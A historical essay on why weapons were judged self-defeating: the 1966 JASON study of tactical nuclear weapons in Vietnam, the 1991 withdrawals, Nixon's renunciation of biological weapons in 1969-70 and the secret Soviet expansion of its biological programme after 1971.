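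The authors estimated that a soldier could receive 40 rem twice without noticing any effect, so a useful barrier had to deliver at least 40 rem. Setting 800 × Y/L equal to 40 gives one megaton for every 20 miles of front. A 100-mile barrier would need five megatons every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year.

The wind would carry much of the dust away. People living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem in each two-week period, and some 400 rem in a year if the wind blew towards them half the time. A dose that size is less deadly spread over months than taken at once, but the paper was right to call the barrier a threat to life. The United States would have had to evacuate friendly populations or knowingly poison hostile ones. The barrier would harm the user's own side even if the enemy never replied, so it comes close to being self-defeating in the strict sense.

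The remaining possibility was to attack supply lines with nuclear weapons week after week. American aircraft were already doing this with conventional bombs in North Vietnam, and had flown about 28,600 attack sorties in a year of the Rolling Thunder campaign. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the air force, had equated one nuclear weapon with twelve conventional sorties. At that rate, replacing the year's sorties would have taken roughly 2,400 nuclear weapons. The bombing had paused for 37 days that year, so 3,000 was a reasonable estimate for a full year. Even that many would not stop the porters and bicycles that kept the Viet Cong supplied.

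### What the same weapons could do to American bases

Unlike its enemy, the American army in South Vietnam concentrated its men, aircraft, fuel and ammunition in 14 large bases, which together contained about 70 target areas, each up to two miles across. Dyson and colleagues estimated that a coordinated guerrilla attack on all these areas with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, each equal to 10,000 tons of TNT, would essentially annihilate American fighting power in the country.

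| | American use | Use against American forces |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons needed | About 3,000 a year to cut supply lines | About 100, once |
| Targets | Small, mobile and hidden by forest | About 70 fixed areas in 14 known bases |
| Casualties per weapon | About 100 in RAC's games, probably fewer in Vietnam | At least 1,700 deaths in an attack on three barracks areas |
| Result | Much less road and rail traffic, while porters and bicycles carry on | Near-total loss of American fighting power |

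The first row alone gives a ratio of thirty to one for a single year, and the American campaign would have to continue into the next. The casualty figure on the right comes from the paper's estimate that explosions of 10 to 20 kilotons at Pleiku, Da Nang and An Khe would kill perhaps 5,000 Americans, about as many casualties as the war was then causing in a year. These bases could not be hidden, and the toll is at least seventeen times what a weapon had achieved in RAC's games.

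The enemy could have attacked the bases with nuclear weapons without using bombers. Guerrillas already came close to the bases on foot, and a nuclear mortar carried in sections, with shells of about 250 pounds, would have been little harder to move than the loads they already carried. According to the paper, porters could bring 50 to 100 such weapons down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in several months, and a submarine could land a few within weeks.

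The ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. A hundred weapons would be enough only if they all worked and went off within an hour or two. The study raised the number to 150 to allow for a failure rate of one half, and it described a drawn-out series of smaller attacks as more likely. It also examined ways to protect the bases. Splitting Da Nang into ten bases would have tripled the perimeter that troops had to defend. Blast shelters could have protected most of the force against smaller attacks for about a tenth of what the United States had already invested in the bases, but building them would have taken time and warned the enemy to expect nuclear war.

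Everything in the right-hand column also depended on what the Soviet Union decided to do. China had too few nuclear weapons for more than sporadic attacks. The Soviet Union had plenty, and its leaders might have felt obliged to respond because they were competing with China to lead the communist world and had already backed down over Cuba in 1962. They might also have held back for fear of a general war. The authors did not claim to know which, but they expected serious damage even if the enemy never used nuclear weapons. Guerrillas in other countries would try to obtain nuclear weapons, which could threaten vulnerable targets such as the Panama Canal and Venezuela's oilfields, and Japan might renounce its treaty obligations to the United States.

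In terms of the sum B − H − R − S, according to the report, the military benefit would be real but indecisive, the damage from a reply possibly enormous, and the damage from imitation and lost support certainly high. Tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam were self-defeating in the wide sense. Except for fallout, the report did not find that the weapons would do more direct harm to American forces than to the enemy.

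### Wars that ended too soon

Other analysts had studied similar wars and found nuclear weapons more effective. In a RAND game of 1957, American forces repelled an invasion of South Vietnam in 26 days and killed 33,000 enemy troops with 34 nuclear weapons, or about 970 per weapon. In another, played in 1961, they killed 140,000 with 208 weapons in 30 days, or about 670 per weapon. RAC's average was 100. Dyson and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how the enemy side was played. RAC had let the enemy players react intelligently to nuclear attack, whereas in RAND's second game 310,000 soldiers marched through mountain passes within a few days, which made them easy targets. They judged RAND's results too high by a factor of about ten.

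A deeper fault, common to RAC's games, was that they stopped too early. Playing out a battle in detail takes many days of real time for each day of imaginary war. To finish at all, designers had to commit large forces to intense battles within days, and forces in such battles are the best targets for nuclear weapons. One RAC game did include a later phase, set a month after the first, when the defenders had scattered into the hills. It lasted 29 hours, and RAC's own analysts described the American division's performance with nuclear weapons as "not impressive".

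The authors then imagined the same games continuing for two or five years under the same rules. Each time they arrived at a stalemate, with the enemy dispersed in the forest and each new strike achieving less than the last. This was only a thought experiment. The authors acknowledged that they had never run a war game, and nobody had played the long version. The Vietnam War was better evidence, because after years of bombing the enemy was already fighting in the dispersed way that the short games left out.

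RAND and RAC also let only the American side use nuclear weapons in their war games. Carte Blanche gave them to both sides and counted civilian casualties, which largely explains why it alarmed people while the other games encouraged them.

### Did the report matter?

Dyson remembered no official reaction to the report, which he said "disappeared from sight". Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect, or even whether anybody had seriously proposed using the weapons. The report's contents were secret but its title was not, and Dyson recalled in an interview that friends in France and Italy saw the title beside his name and wrongly concluded that he favored using them. He still thought the work worthwhile.

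Deitchman, an analyst who had worked on the same summer study, was more hopeful. At a meeting in about September 1966, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the scientists he had already read their report, then asked mostly about a different proposal, a barrier of sensors across the infiltration routes. Deitchman remembered no discussion of nuclear weapons there. But when he returned to a Pentagon job that autumn, he no longer heard talk of using them in Vietnam, and he inferred that McNamara had stopped it. He was writing nearly forty years later and warned readers about his memory. Levi goes further in *JASON's Tactical Lessons*, writing that policymakers shelved the option after the report's four authors argued against it. The order of events is consistent with that account but does not show that the report was the cause.

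The report's first page gives a reason to doubt that it changed anyone's mind. It states that military experts and the public already widely agreed that nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia would bring no advantage worth the political damage. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* quotes this passage as the study's conclusion, but the passage describes existing opinion. The study was meant to replace that intuition with analysis, and it found the intuition correct. Such a finding can still strengthen the position of officials who already agree.

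Military interest returned in early 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh. Commanders remembered Dien Bien Phu, where a siege had ended French rule in 1954. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, who interviewed Deitchman, cites a message of 1 February in which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the Pacific command to examine tactical nuclear options in case the base needed them. The planning was called Fracture Jaw. Johnson cancelled it as soon as he found out, according to the defence website 19FortyFive. Whatever McNamara did in 1966 had not settled the matter for the military, and it took Johnson's order to end it. Conventional bombing and artillery then helped to break the siege.

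Tannenwald's taboo would explain why a president might stop even the planning of nuclear strikes on a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A sceptic can answer that North Vietnam's allies could, as the JASON report stressed. Weinberg's confession indirectly supports the taboo explanation. He and others wrote the report because the idea of nuclear use appalled them, but they put no moral argument in it. If other officials also left out their moral objections, the private papers of the period make planners look more calculating than they were. Historians who find only military reasons in those papers therefore cannot conclude that conscience played no part.

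### The withdrawals of 1991

The US Army gradually lost interest in these weapons. In 1971 it retired the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear gun with a range of a few miles at most, after about ten years. Nuclear artillery shells stayed in service, but they needed special guards, training and procedures, while conventional weapons were becoming accurate enough to destroy many of the same targets. In addition, most of the shells deployed in West Germany could reach only German soil, the problem Carte Blanche had exposed in 1955.

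Colin Powell had served as a young officer with a unit that guarded atomic cannon in Germany, and in 1989 he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officer. In his memoir *My American Journey* (1995) he describes a staff study that recommended giving up nuclear artillery because it was troublesome, costly to modernise and of little use compared with precise conventional weapons. Civilian officials in the Pentagon rejected the proposal. Before the Gulf War of 1991 Powell also had his staff work out what it would take to damage a single Iraqi armoured division dispersed in the desert. They found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and Powell wrote that this removed any doubt he still had about their impracticality in battle. JASON had reached much the same conclusion about jungle warfare 25 years earlier.

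In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw the army's nuclear weapons and the tactical ones aboard its surface ships. The air force kept some of its nuclear bombs in Europe. Dyson calls the withdrawal the largest act of nuclear disarmament in history, and the least widely known. It ranks highest on the ladder of evidence because the army later scrapped its warheads, but the motives were mixed. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved in July. After the failed coup in Moscow in August, Bush also wanted the Soviet government to secure and withdraw its own short-range weapons, which Mikhail Gorbachev promised to do in October. Military doubts about the weapons made them easy to give up, and the collapse of Soviet power explains the timing.

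By 2026 battlefield nuclear weapons had partly returned. The US Army still had none, but the navy had put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine missiles by early 2020 and was developing a new nuclear cruise missile. Russia held an estimated one to two thousand tactical warheads and had announced in 2023 that it was stationing some in Belarus. Pakistan and North Korea had developed short-range nuclear missiles.

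## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease. He did this in the middle of the Cold War and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The US Army, by contrast, kept its battlefield nuclear weapons for another 22 years, until the Soviet bloc was falling apart. The review behind Nixon's decision also covered poison gas, which he kept, so the same officials judged two unpopular weapons in the same months and came to opposite conclusions.

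### An arsenal without an agreed purpose

The American programme dated from 1942. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, writes in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack kept it going after the war. By the late 1960s the army had the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three agents meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. It stored the filled weapons at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) also lists an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The stocks decayed and had to be renewed constantly. Replacing the wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons and $800,000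 a year.

Officials did not agree on what biological weapons were for. The Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, from October 1969, begins with the admission that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological warfare. Successive governments had ruled out using lethal germs first, but the option of using crop diseases and non-lethal agents first remained open. The Joint Chiefs' orders required the president's approval for any use. The staff described the lethal agents as strategic weapons for attacking whole populations. In theory, the threat of retaliating with them deterred a Soviet germ attack.

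The armed services had little interest in biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on these weapons, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Fort Detrick struggled to find a service that would buy what it developed. An air force planner has to know how many aircraft to send, and for most diseases nobody could tell him. Meselson also doubted that any biological weapon had ever been formally adopted, which is hard to reconcile with the filled munitions at Pine Bluff. But his account of the services' reluctance fits what followed, since none of them fought for these weapons as the air force would have fought for its bombers.

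### Sheep, Okinawa and Vietnam

In March 1968, nerve agent from an open-air test at Dugway drifted off the site and killed sheep nearby. Tucker puts the number at 3,000, but other counts exceed 6,000. The army was slow to admit the test, and later paid the sheep's owner without accepting responsibility. In February 1969, NBC broadcast a documentary on the affair and on the army's practice of sinking old chemical weapons at sea. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, watched it with his wife. When she asked what he knew about the subject, he had to say he knew nothing. He became one of the weapons programme's most persistent critics.

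In July 1969, nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa, exposing American soldiers. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story ten days later, and the Japanese public learned that the United States kept chemical weapons on the island.

Both accidents involved chemicals, but biological weapons were blamed too because the government, the press and the army all spoke of chemical and biological warfare, or "CBW", as if it were one thing.

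The Vietnam War added a different kind of pressure. American forces were using herbicides to strip the forest and tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of cover, and many governments thought both practices violated the Geneva Protocol. Thousands of scientists sent President Lyndon Johnson a petition on the subject (Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). In late 1969, Sweden proposed a United Nations resolution declaring that the Protocol covered such chemicals, and only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

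Meanwhile, Congress had started to cut funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove the entire $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research. In August, Senator Thomas McIntyre proposed an amendment to restrict open-air testing, stop the purchase of delivery systems made specifically for these agents, and require a report to Congress twice a year. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird supported the amendment, and his staff helped draft it.

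In July Britain had also presented a draft treaty at the disarmament talks in Geneva. It would ban only biological weapons, because British diplomats thought agreement on chemical weapons would take much longer. The Soviet bloc wanted a single treaty for both. The United States now had to take a position, and Charles Yost, its ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without one.

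### Seven months of review

Laird had asked for a review before most of this happened. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". Kissinger agreed and told Nixon that the policy was uncertain and public concern was growing. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59), issued on 28 May, Kissinger (1969) ordered a study of the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the aims of research and the American position on arms control.

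A committee of officials from several departments, led by Ronald Spiers of the State Department, had until 5 September to report. Three working groups divided the task into foreign capabilities, military uses and diplomacy.

The president's science advisers did their own study that summer. They thought biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to take effect, and so of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pressed these conclusions on Kissinger in a memorandum of 22 October, summarised by Wampler (2001) in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*. DuBridge added that if Nixon agreed, he should publicise the decision widely, because earlier policy had left behind a "large reservoir of skepticism,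 cynicism, and incredulity".

Two Pentagon offices wrote conflicting papers. The staff of the Joint Chiefs wanted to expand the chemical programme and keep the biological one. The Office of Systems Analysis, whose civilians checked the services' requests against estimates of cost and effect, largely followed the science advisers and wanted to keep only the research needed for defence. Laird withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper.

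The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists two complaints to Kissinger that the Pentagon was late, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. In August, Laird told the official in charge of the Pentagon's contribution to consult him as the papers took shape, and added by hand that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it".

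The Army Staff had almost no part in the process, although the army owned the weapons. When a review group met under Kissinger on 30 October, the Joint Chiefs had representatives there but the Army Staff did not, according to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019). The officers who knew most about the weapons, and had most to lose, therefore had to rely on others to speak for them. Because hardly anyone asked for the army's view, the process offers little evidence of whether the army changed its mind.

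At that meeting Kissinger had the eleven issues in the draft report grouped into three: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol, including how it applied to tear gas and herbicides. This meant that officials would vote on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Laird had been telling his staff since the summer to stop saying "CBW", also to keep the two separate.

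The National Security Council met on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping a biological programme, and nobody supported him. DuBridge said that the public was very interested and that the value of being able to retaliate with germs was unclear. Laird worried that opponents of biological warfare would go on to oppose chemical warfare too. Nixon agreed that the two should be treated separately and said that public relations mattered a great deal.

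A week later he made the announcement. In the orders, printed in full in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he renounced every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and asked Laird for a plan to dispose of the stocks. He also ended the government's use of the term "CBW". The United States would continue defensive research, including research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. Wright points out that whether research was permitted therefore depended on the motive behind it, which outsiders cannot easily check.

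The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Laird's inventory of July 1970 included 220 pounds of anthrax. He planned to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. These are the top two rungs on the ladder of evidence. But in 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

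### The case against the weapon

The National Security Council's staff set out most of the case against biological weapons in their October summary. An enemy's germ attack would take time to detect, and American germs sent in reply would take more time to deliver and to infect anyone. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have destroyed the cities the germs were meant for. The staff also called germs "relatively uncontrollable" and hard to predict, and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought the non-lethal ones might help only in a surprise attack on a poor country that couldn't retaliate. Keeping either kind would do serious political damage.

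In his announcement, Nixon put the danger of losing control first. He said the weapons might "produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations".

Another argument against biological weapons was that other countries would copy them. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could build them, which suited the few that had. A cheap weapon that could kill on the same scale would give dozens of other countries that power, and people later called biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb". Wright quotes an observer who wrote in 1964 that it was obviously to the advantage of great powers "to keep war very expensive". Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969 that the spread of these weapons would change the balance of power, and that both the United States and the Soviet Union would lose by it.

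These arguments amount to different judgements about the weapon:

| Argument | Place in the sum | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Germs act slowly, and a reply in kind would come too late | Small benefit (B) | Useless |
| Nuclear weapons already do the same job | Small benefit (B) | Useless |
| The effects are hard to predict | Small benefit (B), and blowback (H) if the germs stray | Useless, or self-defeating in the strict sense |
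| Disease might persist or spread after the war | Blowback (H) | Self-defeating in the strict sense |
| Poorer states would copy a cheap weapon | Imitation (S) | Self-defeating in the wide sense |
| Keeping it would anger allies, Congress and the public | Lost support (S) | Self-defeating in the wide sense |

Of the six, only the danger that disease would stray or linger fits wholly within the strict sense of self-defeating, and it was the weakest for the actual American stockpile. Tucker points out that none of the stockpile's agents spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. Some danger remained because some germs can survive for years in soil or animals, but an attacker an ocean away from its target had less to fear from this than most.

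But the arguments also reinforce each other. A weapon with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 1,000 fails the strict test once the probability of blowback passes one in a hundred. If nuclear weapons already provide nine tenths of that benefit, the benefit of adding biological weapons falls to 1 and the limit falls to one in a thousand. So a government with nuclear weapons can reject biological weapons over a risk that a government without nuclear weapons might accept. For the same reason, nobody could expect the American reasoning to persuade a poor country with a powerful enemy.

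The staff said almost nothing about other countries imitating the United States. They noted that biological weapons were cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them, but they did not argue that the United States should give them up so that others would not want them. That argument came from people outside the committee, such as Swyter and Meselson. If it influenced Nixon, it did not reach him through the staff's list of options.

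### What the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep

Because the Soviet Union was working on both chemical and biological weapons, the chiefs wanted to be able to answer an attack with the same kind of weapon, so that a president would not have to choose between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war. They saw biological weapons as filling a gap between conventional and nuclear ones. Mauroni (2014) still defends this view in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, arguing that chemical and biological weapons served as a buffer against escalation and helped make up for the enemy's larger numbers.

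Some soldiers had gone further. General J. H. Rothschild, a retired head of the biological programme, claimed in 1964 that the United States could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis over the Soviet Union. The disease usually disables people without killing them. This would have been a first use of germs, which the policy on non-lethal agents did not rule out.

The chiefs also disliked giving up any option before they knew what the enemy would do with it. Meselson joked that they would have resisted a ban on fly swatters as a bad precedent. But they had reason to be cautious, because the United States knew very little about Soviet work, and a country that closes its laboratories needs years to catch up if it was wrong to close them.

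American intelligence gave them some support. An estimate from early 1969, reprinted by Mauroni, reported recent evidence that the Soviet Union was now developing biological weapons as well as defences against them. It also cited signs that Soviet commanders might be allowed to use germs if their forces were being driven back. But the analysts could not say which agents existed or in what quantities. They thought Soviet leaders were highly unlikely to open a war with germs and probably doubted their value on the battlefield, because the effects were slow and unpredictable. If they were right, Soviet planners shared the American doubts, and a matching arsenal would have deterred an attack that was already unlikely.

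The chiefs' main difficulty was over retaliation in kind. Threatening to retaliate with biological weapons adds to deterrence only if they would hurt the enemy more, or sooner, than the other available responses, and the staff found that they would do neither. Wheeler did not press the point at the November meeting once he saw that he was alone. After the announcement, Time's *Defense* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument" about matching the Soviet Union.

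### Why the nerve gas survived

In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, including roughly 13,000 tons of old mustard agent that Laird's office wanted to destroy. The military kept enough in West Germany for about five days of large-scale fighting. Gas had caused every recent scandal, and foreign governments objected to it at least as strongly as to biological weapons.

Nixon kept the chemical arsenal because his advisers thought it was useful. Nerve agents act within minutes, so a commander can use them in an ongoing battle. An army under chemical attack has to fight in masks and heavy clothing, and it can impose the same handicap on the attacker by returning fire with gas. The evidence of a Soviet threat was also stronger than for biological weapons, since intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was better equipped than the United States for chemical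 war in Europe. In his August statement on the McIntyre amendment, Laird argued that armies in the twentieth century had used lethal gas only against opponents who could not deter them or reply at once. Italy's war in Ethiopia and Japan's in China fit that claim.

Some officials argued that gas was redundant too. Nuclear weapons might deter a chemical attack on their own, and the threat to use them might be more believable if the United States had no gas to use instead. NATO's other members showed no sign of supporting the larger chemical force that serious retaliation would need. The staff noted that defenders of gas had not properly answered what use it would be once nuclear weapons were being used, or how likely a European war was in which both sides used gas but no nuclear weapons. The decision on chemical weapons therefore rested on a much less thorough examination than the decision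 to give up biological weapons.

Laird also needed to protect the chemical weapons programme from the unpopularity of the biological one. He thought the public lumped the two together, and that he could save the chemical programme by giving up biological weapons. In a memorandum of 9 December, he explained the new terminology to his colleagues at length and listed how the programmes differed in strategy, deterrent value and use in retaliation.

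Nixon also accepted some limits on chemical weapons. He extended the American promise not to use lethal gas first to cover disabling chemicals, and sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He left out tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using every day. The government produced no new chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987, partly because Congress made it difficult, and finished destroying the stockpile in 2023.

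### Meselson and Kissinger

In the summer of 1963, Meselson took a job at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to study biological and chemical weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked the colonel showing him around why the army made anthrax. The colonel replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

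Meselson thought the best possible reason for the United States to give up biological weapons was that the last thing it should want was a strategic weapon anyone could afford. He considered this argument unanswerable. It could also persuade officials who felt no horror at the weapon but wanted their country to stay ahead.

For several years Meselson got nowhere. The agency's director raised the subject with the White House, which was busy and handed it back. A petition to Johnson that Meselson helped to organise in 1966 produced no public reply. His position changed when Nixon chose Kissinger, who had worked in the next building at Harvard. The two had eaten lunch in the same kitchen, attended a monthly arms control seminar and, while both were going through divorces, sat in Kissinger's office complaining about how cold Harvard was. Around the time of the appointment they ran into each other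 at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

Meselson wrote out a list of steps on a yellow pad, as he would before an experiment. One was to keep in close touch with Kissinger. He called on young congressional assistants, who were always looking for material for their employers. On the day Laird asked for the review, Meselson was giving secret evidence to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where he called germs a totally unpredictable weapon that a nuclear power did not need. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger later told him that the book had made a strong impression on the president.

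Meselson wrote sober papers for private circulation. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol from September 1969. He presented himself as a scientific and military adviser and left moral appeals to others. He avoided publishing warnings about germ weapons because he feared giving somebody the idea, but he did encourage journalists to cover the scientists' petition.

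Most of this comes from Meselson's own recollections at 94, and people tend to remember their own arguments as the ones that won. The documents confirm part of it. Kissinger did receive his papers, and the science advisers and the Systems Analysis office reached conclusions much like his. Haas's account of expert influence predicts this order, with the argument appearing first among specialists and only later in official papers. But the specialists needed access to senior officials. Meselson's advice to others was "Go to the top", and he admitted that without knowing Kissinger he might not have managed it.

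### Toxins

The November announcement left out toxins. These are chemicals that cannot multiply or infect anyone, but at the time the army could make them only by using living organisms. The small American stock consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of a toxin that causes severe food poisoning, and traces of others. The Joint Chiefs thought only the food-poisoning toxin was worth further research.

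On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second, shorter review. The chiefs wanted to keep the right to make and store toxins by any method. Laird's department wanted to keep the option of toxins made by chemical synthesis, and supported research into synthesis, which nobody yet knew how to do on a useful scale. The State Department wanted to give up toxins altogether. DuBridge agreed that toxins were chemicals, because germs reproduce and toxins do not. If classification alone had decided the matter, the United States would have kept toxins along with nerve gas.

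Meselson's paper "What Policy for Toxins?" dealt mostly with technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells, but he added a section on the president's authority and credibility. That section drew on a *Washington Post* editorial that, as he remembered it, asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, so Meselson may have misremembered the wording. Nixon had to choose a policy on toxins in February 1970, while he was staying at Key Biscayne, Florida. Kissinger had recommended the middle course, according to Meselson, and that evening telephoned a mutual friend to find the paper. Nixon then gave up all toxins, however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that nobody cared much about toxins and that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president.

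If Kissinger's account is right, the weapon's effect on its user had little to do with the decision. Nixon had just won praise for giving up biological weapons and did not want to lose it over a few hundred pounds of toxins that his generals barely wanted. In terms of the sum, B was close to zero, so even a small political loss was enough to outweigh it.

### Why Nixon decided as he did

Tucker calls the official reasons for giving up biological weapons "demonstrably false". By his account, years of army trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions. In 1964 the army held night tests over the Pacific with caged monkeys on tugboats, and the results suggested that an attack could reach a whole city's population. If Tucker is right, the programme had recently succeeded when Nixon ended it.

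The trials are good evidence that germs would work, but weaker evidence that they would be useful. Trials with monkeys on tugboats in a steady breeze can show that an agent arrives alive, but a planner also needs to know how many people it will disable, on which day, and what the enemy will do in the meantime. Trials also could not change the fact that the United States could already destroy a city with nuclear weapons. A second way of doing so, however reliable, added little.

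Tucker finds it more plausible that defence planners feared the "poor man's atomic bomb". On this view Nixon knew that the weapons worked, and public statements that they had little military value were meant to discourage other governments from building them. The fear that poor states would copy the weapons does make sense only if the weapons worked. Wright also thinks that the fear of cheap weapons may have been decisive. Both accounts fit Meselson's reasoning well, but neither Tucker nor Wright cites a document in which Nixon or Kissinger gives this as the reason, and the staff's silence on the point counts against it.

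Vietnam gave Nixon a simpler motive. By giving up biological weapons, he could answer his critics while keeping tear gas, herbicides and the chance to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. Wright likewise describes a compromise in which the government gave up the weapons with the least military use. Mauroni calls the reason for the review "largely political, not pragmatic", and Nixon's behaviour supports this view. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could never have achieved such a thing.

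Nixon gave up biological rather than chemical weapons because Laird, the science advisers and the council's staff saw some military use for gas and almost none for germs, so he could give up germs without losing much. Politics explains why there was a review in 1969 and why Nixon announced the result so publicly, but not why he chose biological weapons. The sheep deaths, the leak on Okinawa and the herbicides all involved chemical agents, so a president who wanted only to quiet the public would have started with chemical weapons. Moral revulsion doesn't explain the choice either, since few people found nerve gas any less repugnant.

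In *The Biology of Doom* (1999), Ed Regis calls the decision naive and one of the grandest failures in recent political history, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then broke it. Tucker replies that many more states would probably have sought such weapons if the United States had kept its own. Both claims are hard to test, but the argument that a nuclear power did not need biological weapons applied equally to the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders were not persuaded by it.

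## The Soviet Union expands its biological programme, 1971–1992

In the late 1960s some officials in the Soviet Ministry of Defence doubted biological weapons for much the same reasons as Nixon's advisers. They thought the programme was ineffective and saw no need for it while Soviet nuclear forces were growing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes this account to Domaradskij, a scientist who worked on the weapons. The Communist Party's Central Committee nevertheless approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. About four months later, the Soviet government signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

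### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the final text commits members to consult one another and to cooperate with any investigation that the UN Security Council starts. The Soviet Union could use its veto in the Council to block an investigation of itself.

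Signing the Biological Weapons Convention therefore had very little downside for Soviet leaders, so their signature is hardly better evidence of what they thought about biological weapons than a speech would be.

The Soviet Union had done something similar in 1928, when it ratified the Geneva Protocol and its military leaders secretly ordered work on germ weapons. The order did not violate the Protocol, which banned only use. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet government read the Protocol as a pledge not to use such weapons first. The programme that followed the 1972 treaty, by contrast, was illegal from the day the treaty took effect.

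### The general and the chemist

The new biological weapons programme was the largest any country has ever had. It drew on the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health, and on Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian producer of medicines but answered to the military. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to start mass production if the leadership expected a major war. Biopreparat alone employed more than 30,000 people.

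Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor, had run the older programme since 1954. In the Second World War he had organised the evacuation of some 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov before the Germans took the city. He believed in biological weapons and needed an answer to the doubters in his own ministry.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist still in his thirties, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up. It was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had suppressed the subject until 1964. By the early 1970s Ovchinnikov was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest body. He told its members that the new genetics would make better weapons and that the Americans were probably working on them already. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the Central Committee would never pay for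 ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation. Several of the scientists Zilinskas interviewed thought that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and research funds.

The Politburo left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence, and within it to the General Staff. Once officials knew that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, favoured something, they told one another that "there is an opinion" and stopped asking questions.

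### Why the American decision did not persuade Moscow

Historians have little evidence about the decision to expand the programme. The Russian government still keeps the documents of 1969–1971 secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny it. Most of what is known comes from Biopreparat scientists, who had no access to top-level decisions. This reverses the usual difficulty with the ladder of evidence. The factories and budgets leave no doubt that Soviet leaders wanted the weapons, but historians lack the private papers that would explain why.

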